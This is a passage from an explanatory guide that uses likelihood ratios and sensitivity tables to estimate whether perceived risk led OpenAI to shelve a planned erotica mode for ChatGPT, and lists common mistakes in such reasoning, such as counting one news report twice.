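Before Altman's October promise, xAI had already given Grok a flirtatious companion called Ani, and Character.ai and Replika had built businesses on AI companions (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The promise is weak evidence that OpenAI had judged erotica safe, because Altman may have been following competitors when people were reportedly spending less time on ChatGPT.

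The scandal over Grok's images followed around the New Year. OpenAI's plan excluded images, so the scandal revealed little about the dangers of erotic text. Engadget reports that it made investors more nervous, which counts against the claim. It may also have made OpenAI's leaders listen more carefully to warnings about minors, which counts for the claim. There is no way to tell which effect was larger, so the ratio is 1.0 and the probability stays at 26%.

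### Look for documents

No internal memo on the decision has become public. Two weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes work with more than 170 mental health experts. That work reduced by 65–80% the responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. The page shows that OpenAI took the danger to distressed users seriously and thought it was reducing it.

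The Wall Street Journal's account is more informative. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, made up of eight outside experts, and all of them objected to the plan. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get around the age check, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Employees had separately raised concerns about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and users neglecting real relationships.

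Warnings this strong were perhaps 90% likely if risk later decided the matter, and 50% likely if it didn't, because people object to erotica for many reasons. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which raises the probability that risk decided the matter to 39%.

But neither the council nor these employees made the decision, and OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite their concerns. OpenAI is about half as likely to have said this if risk decided the matter two months later (30%, against 60% if it didn't). That ratio of 0.5 brings the probability that risk decided the matter back to 24%.

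Altman's promise had also surprised his own staff, so it shouldn't be read as the result of a company review. In early January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had criticized the plan. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI told her that the firing was related to discrimination, an allegation she denies. An outsider can note that a senior person objected, but can't infer that OpenAI fired her for objecting.

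The last piece of evidence is OpenAI's explanation that it lacked "empirical evidence" on the effects of erotic chats. This deserves only limited trust, because companies like to describe a retreat as careful research. It deserves some because OpenAI had mostly cited other priorities earlier that month and could have done so again. If OpenAI was 75% likely to give this explanation when it was true and 50% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the final probability is 32%.

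### State a conclusion with a probability

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio (author's judgment) | Probability that risk decided the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 50% |
| Problems in training the model | 0.8 | 44% |
| Lawsuits and official inquiries | 0.8 | 39% |
| Other consumer products cut the same week | 0.5 | 24% |
| No attempt to gain publicity | 1.1 | 26% |
| Rivals' moves | 1.0 | 26% |
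| Warnings from advisers and staff | 1.8 | 39% |
| Plan to go ahead despite the warnings | 0.5 | 24% |
| Stated need for more research | 1.5 | 32% |

There is about a one in three chance that OpenAI would have launched the feature if its leaders had thought it safe. More likely, they saw the danger but would have dropped the plan even if they hadn't.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know whether the claim is true, which is only roughly right here. For example, investors worried about OpenAI's reputation partly because of the lawsuits, so those two rows of the table overlap, and multiplying both ratios may lower the probability too much.

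### How far the answer moves with other values

The next table repeats the calculation twice, with values a little less favorable to the claim and then a little more favorable.

| Evidence | Less favorable ratio | Running total | More favorable ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 40% | | 60% |
| Problems in training the model | 0.7 | 32% | 0.9 | 57% |
| Lawsuits and official inquiries | 0.7 | 25% | 0.9 | 55% |
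| Other consumer products cut | 0.4 | 12% | 0.6 | 42% |
| No attempt to gain publicity | 1.0 | 12% | 1.2 | 47% |
| Rivals' moves | 1.0 | 12% | 1.0 | 47% |
| Warnings from advisers and staff | 1.5 | 16% | 2.2 | 66% |
| Plan to go ahead anyway | 0.4 | 7% | 0.6 | 54% |
| Stated need for more research | 1.2 | 9% | 1.8 | 68% |

None of these values is unreasonable, yet the answer ranges from 9% to 68%. An outsider who reported only "32%" would claim far more precision than the evidence allows. A clumsier but more honest estimate would be "perhaps one in three, but anywhere from one in ten to two in three."

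Changing one value at a time also shows where more reporting would be most useful. If the cuts to Sora and shopping had nothing to do with the erotica plan, their ratio should be close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8, and keeping the other values from the first calculation, raises the answer from 32% to 43%. A reporter with one question for a former OpenAI executive might therefore ask whether the company made all three decisions in the same meeting.

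### Counting one report twice

The Decoder, Futurism and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* all covered the council's warning by relaying The Wall Street Journal. An outsider who treated two of these articles as separate evidence would apply the ratio of 1.8 twice and end at 46% instead of 32%. Counting all three would give 61% and reverse the conclusion, even though the extra articles added no new evidence.

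Coverage of the other decisions repeated sources in the same way. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) and Tom's Guide both reported the spokesperson's statement on the March delay. Sriram's Reuters story on the indefinite hold relayed the Financial Times report and noted that OpenAI hadn't immediately responded.

Original news reports can share a source too. The Financial Times put the age-prediction error above 10%, and The Wall Street Journal put it at about 12%. Both figures could come from the same internal test, or even the same employee, so they should count as one measurement unless an outsider can show otherwise.

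The opposite mistake is to count each article as only one piece of evidence. The council's warning and OpenAI's plan to ignore it came from the same report, but they are separate facts that support different conclusions, so each gets its own ratio.

### What the final sentence may claim

A journalist or regulator has to turn all this into a sentence, which could make one of three claims.

**OpenAI saw a risk (at least 95% likely).** It planned an age check, limited the feature to text, consulted mental health experts and heard its own advisers object. One good document would have been enough to support this claim.

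Concluding that **the risk decided the matter** also requires evidence against the other explanations, and there isn't enough here. The probability that it did is about one in three.

The claim that OpenAI rated the risk higher than xAI did requires evidence about both companies' estimates for similar products at about the same time. Nothing public shows what xAI's leaders thought Ani would do to lonely or underage users, so an outsider should leave this claim out. xAI's leaders could even have expected more harm than OpenAI did and released Ani anyway because they had more to gain.

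A defensible reading is that OpenAI knew erotic chats could harm teenagers and emotionally dependent users, but would probably have shelved the feature in March 2026 even without that concern. "Probably" here means about a two-in-three chance.

### Common mistakes

In August 2026, OpenAI then launched ChatGPT for Teens, which bans romantic language and automatically enrolls every user it detects as under 18 (Constantin (2026), *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI could believe that a chatbot suits adults but not 14-year-olds, a distinction Altman had compared to R-rated films in October 2025 (Fortune (2025)). Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, therefore claimed more than the evidence supports by calling the launch "an admission by the company that it knows its chatbot is harmful".

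Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the advocacy group Common Sense Media then tested the teen version and found that its protections didn't work as promised. Those tests are evidence of how well OpenAI protects teenagers, but they can't show what its leaders believed in March.

| Mistake | How it shows itself | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
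| Treating a precaution as a confession | Words such as "admits" or "admission" where the company only changed a product | Say what changed and when, then list the other explanations |
| Merging several decisions | One reason has to explain delays months apart | Date each decision and record the reason given at the time |
| Counting one source twice | Several articles share a quotation or a figure | Trace each fact to the first report and count it once |
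| Taking a warning for a decision | Advisers or staff stand in for "the company" | Find out who decided, and what they did after the warning |
| Looking only at the risky product | The account omits what else the company cut | Check whether harmless projects ended at the same time |
| Ranking two companies from one company's records | "More worried than its rival", with no evidence about the rival | Find the rival's own estimate or drop the comparison |
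| Giving one exact probability | A figure such as 32% with no range | Repeat the calculation with other reasonable values |
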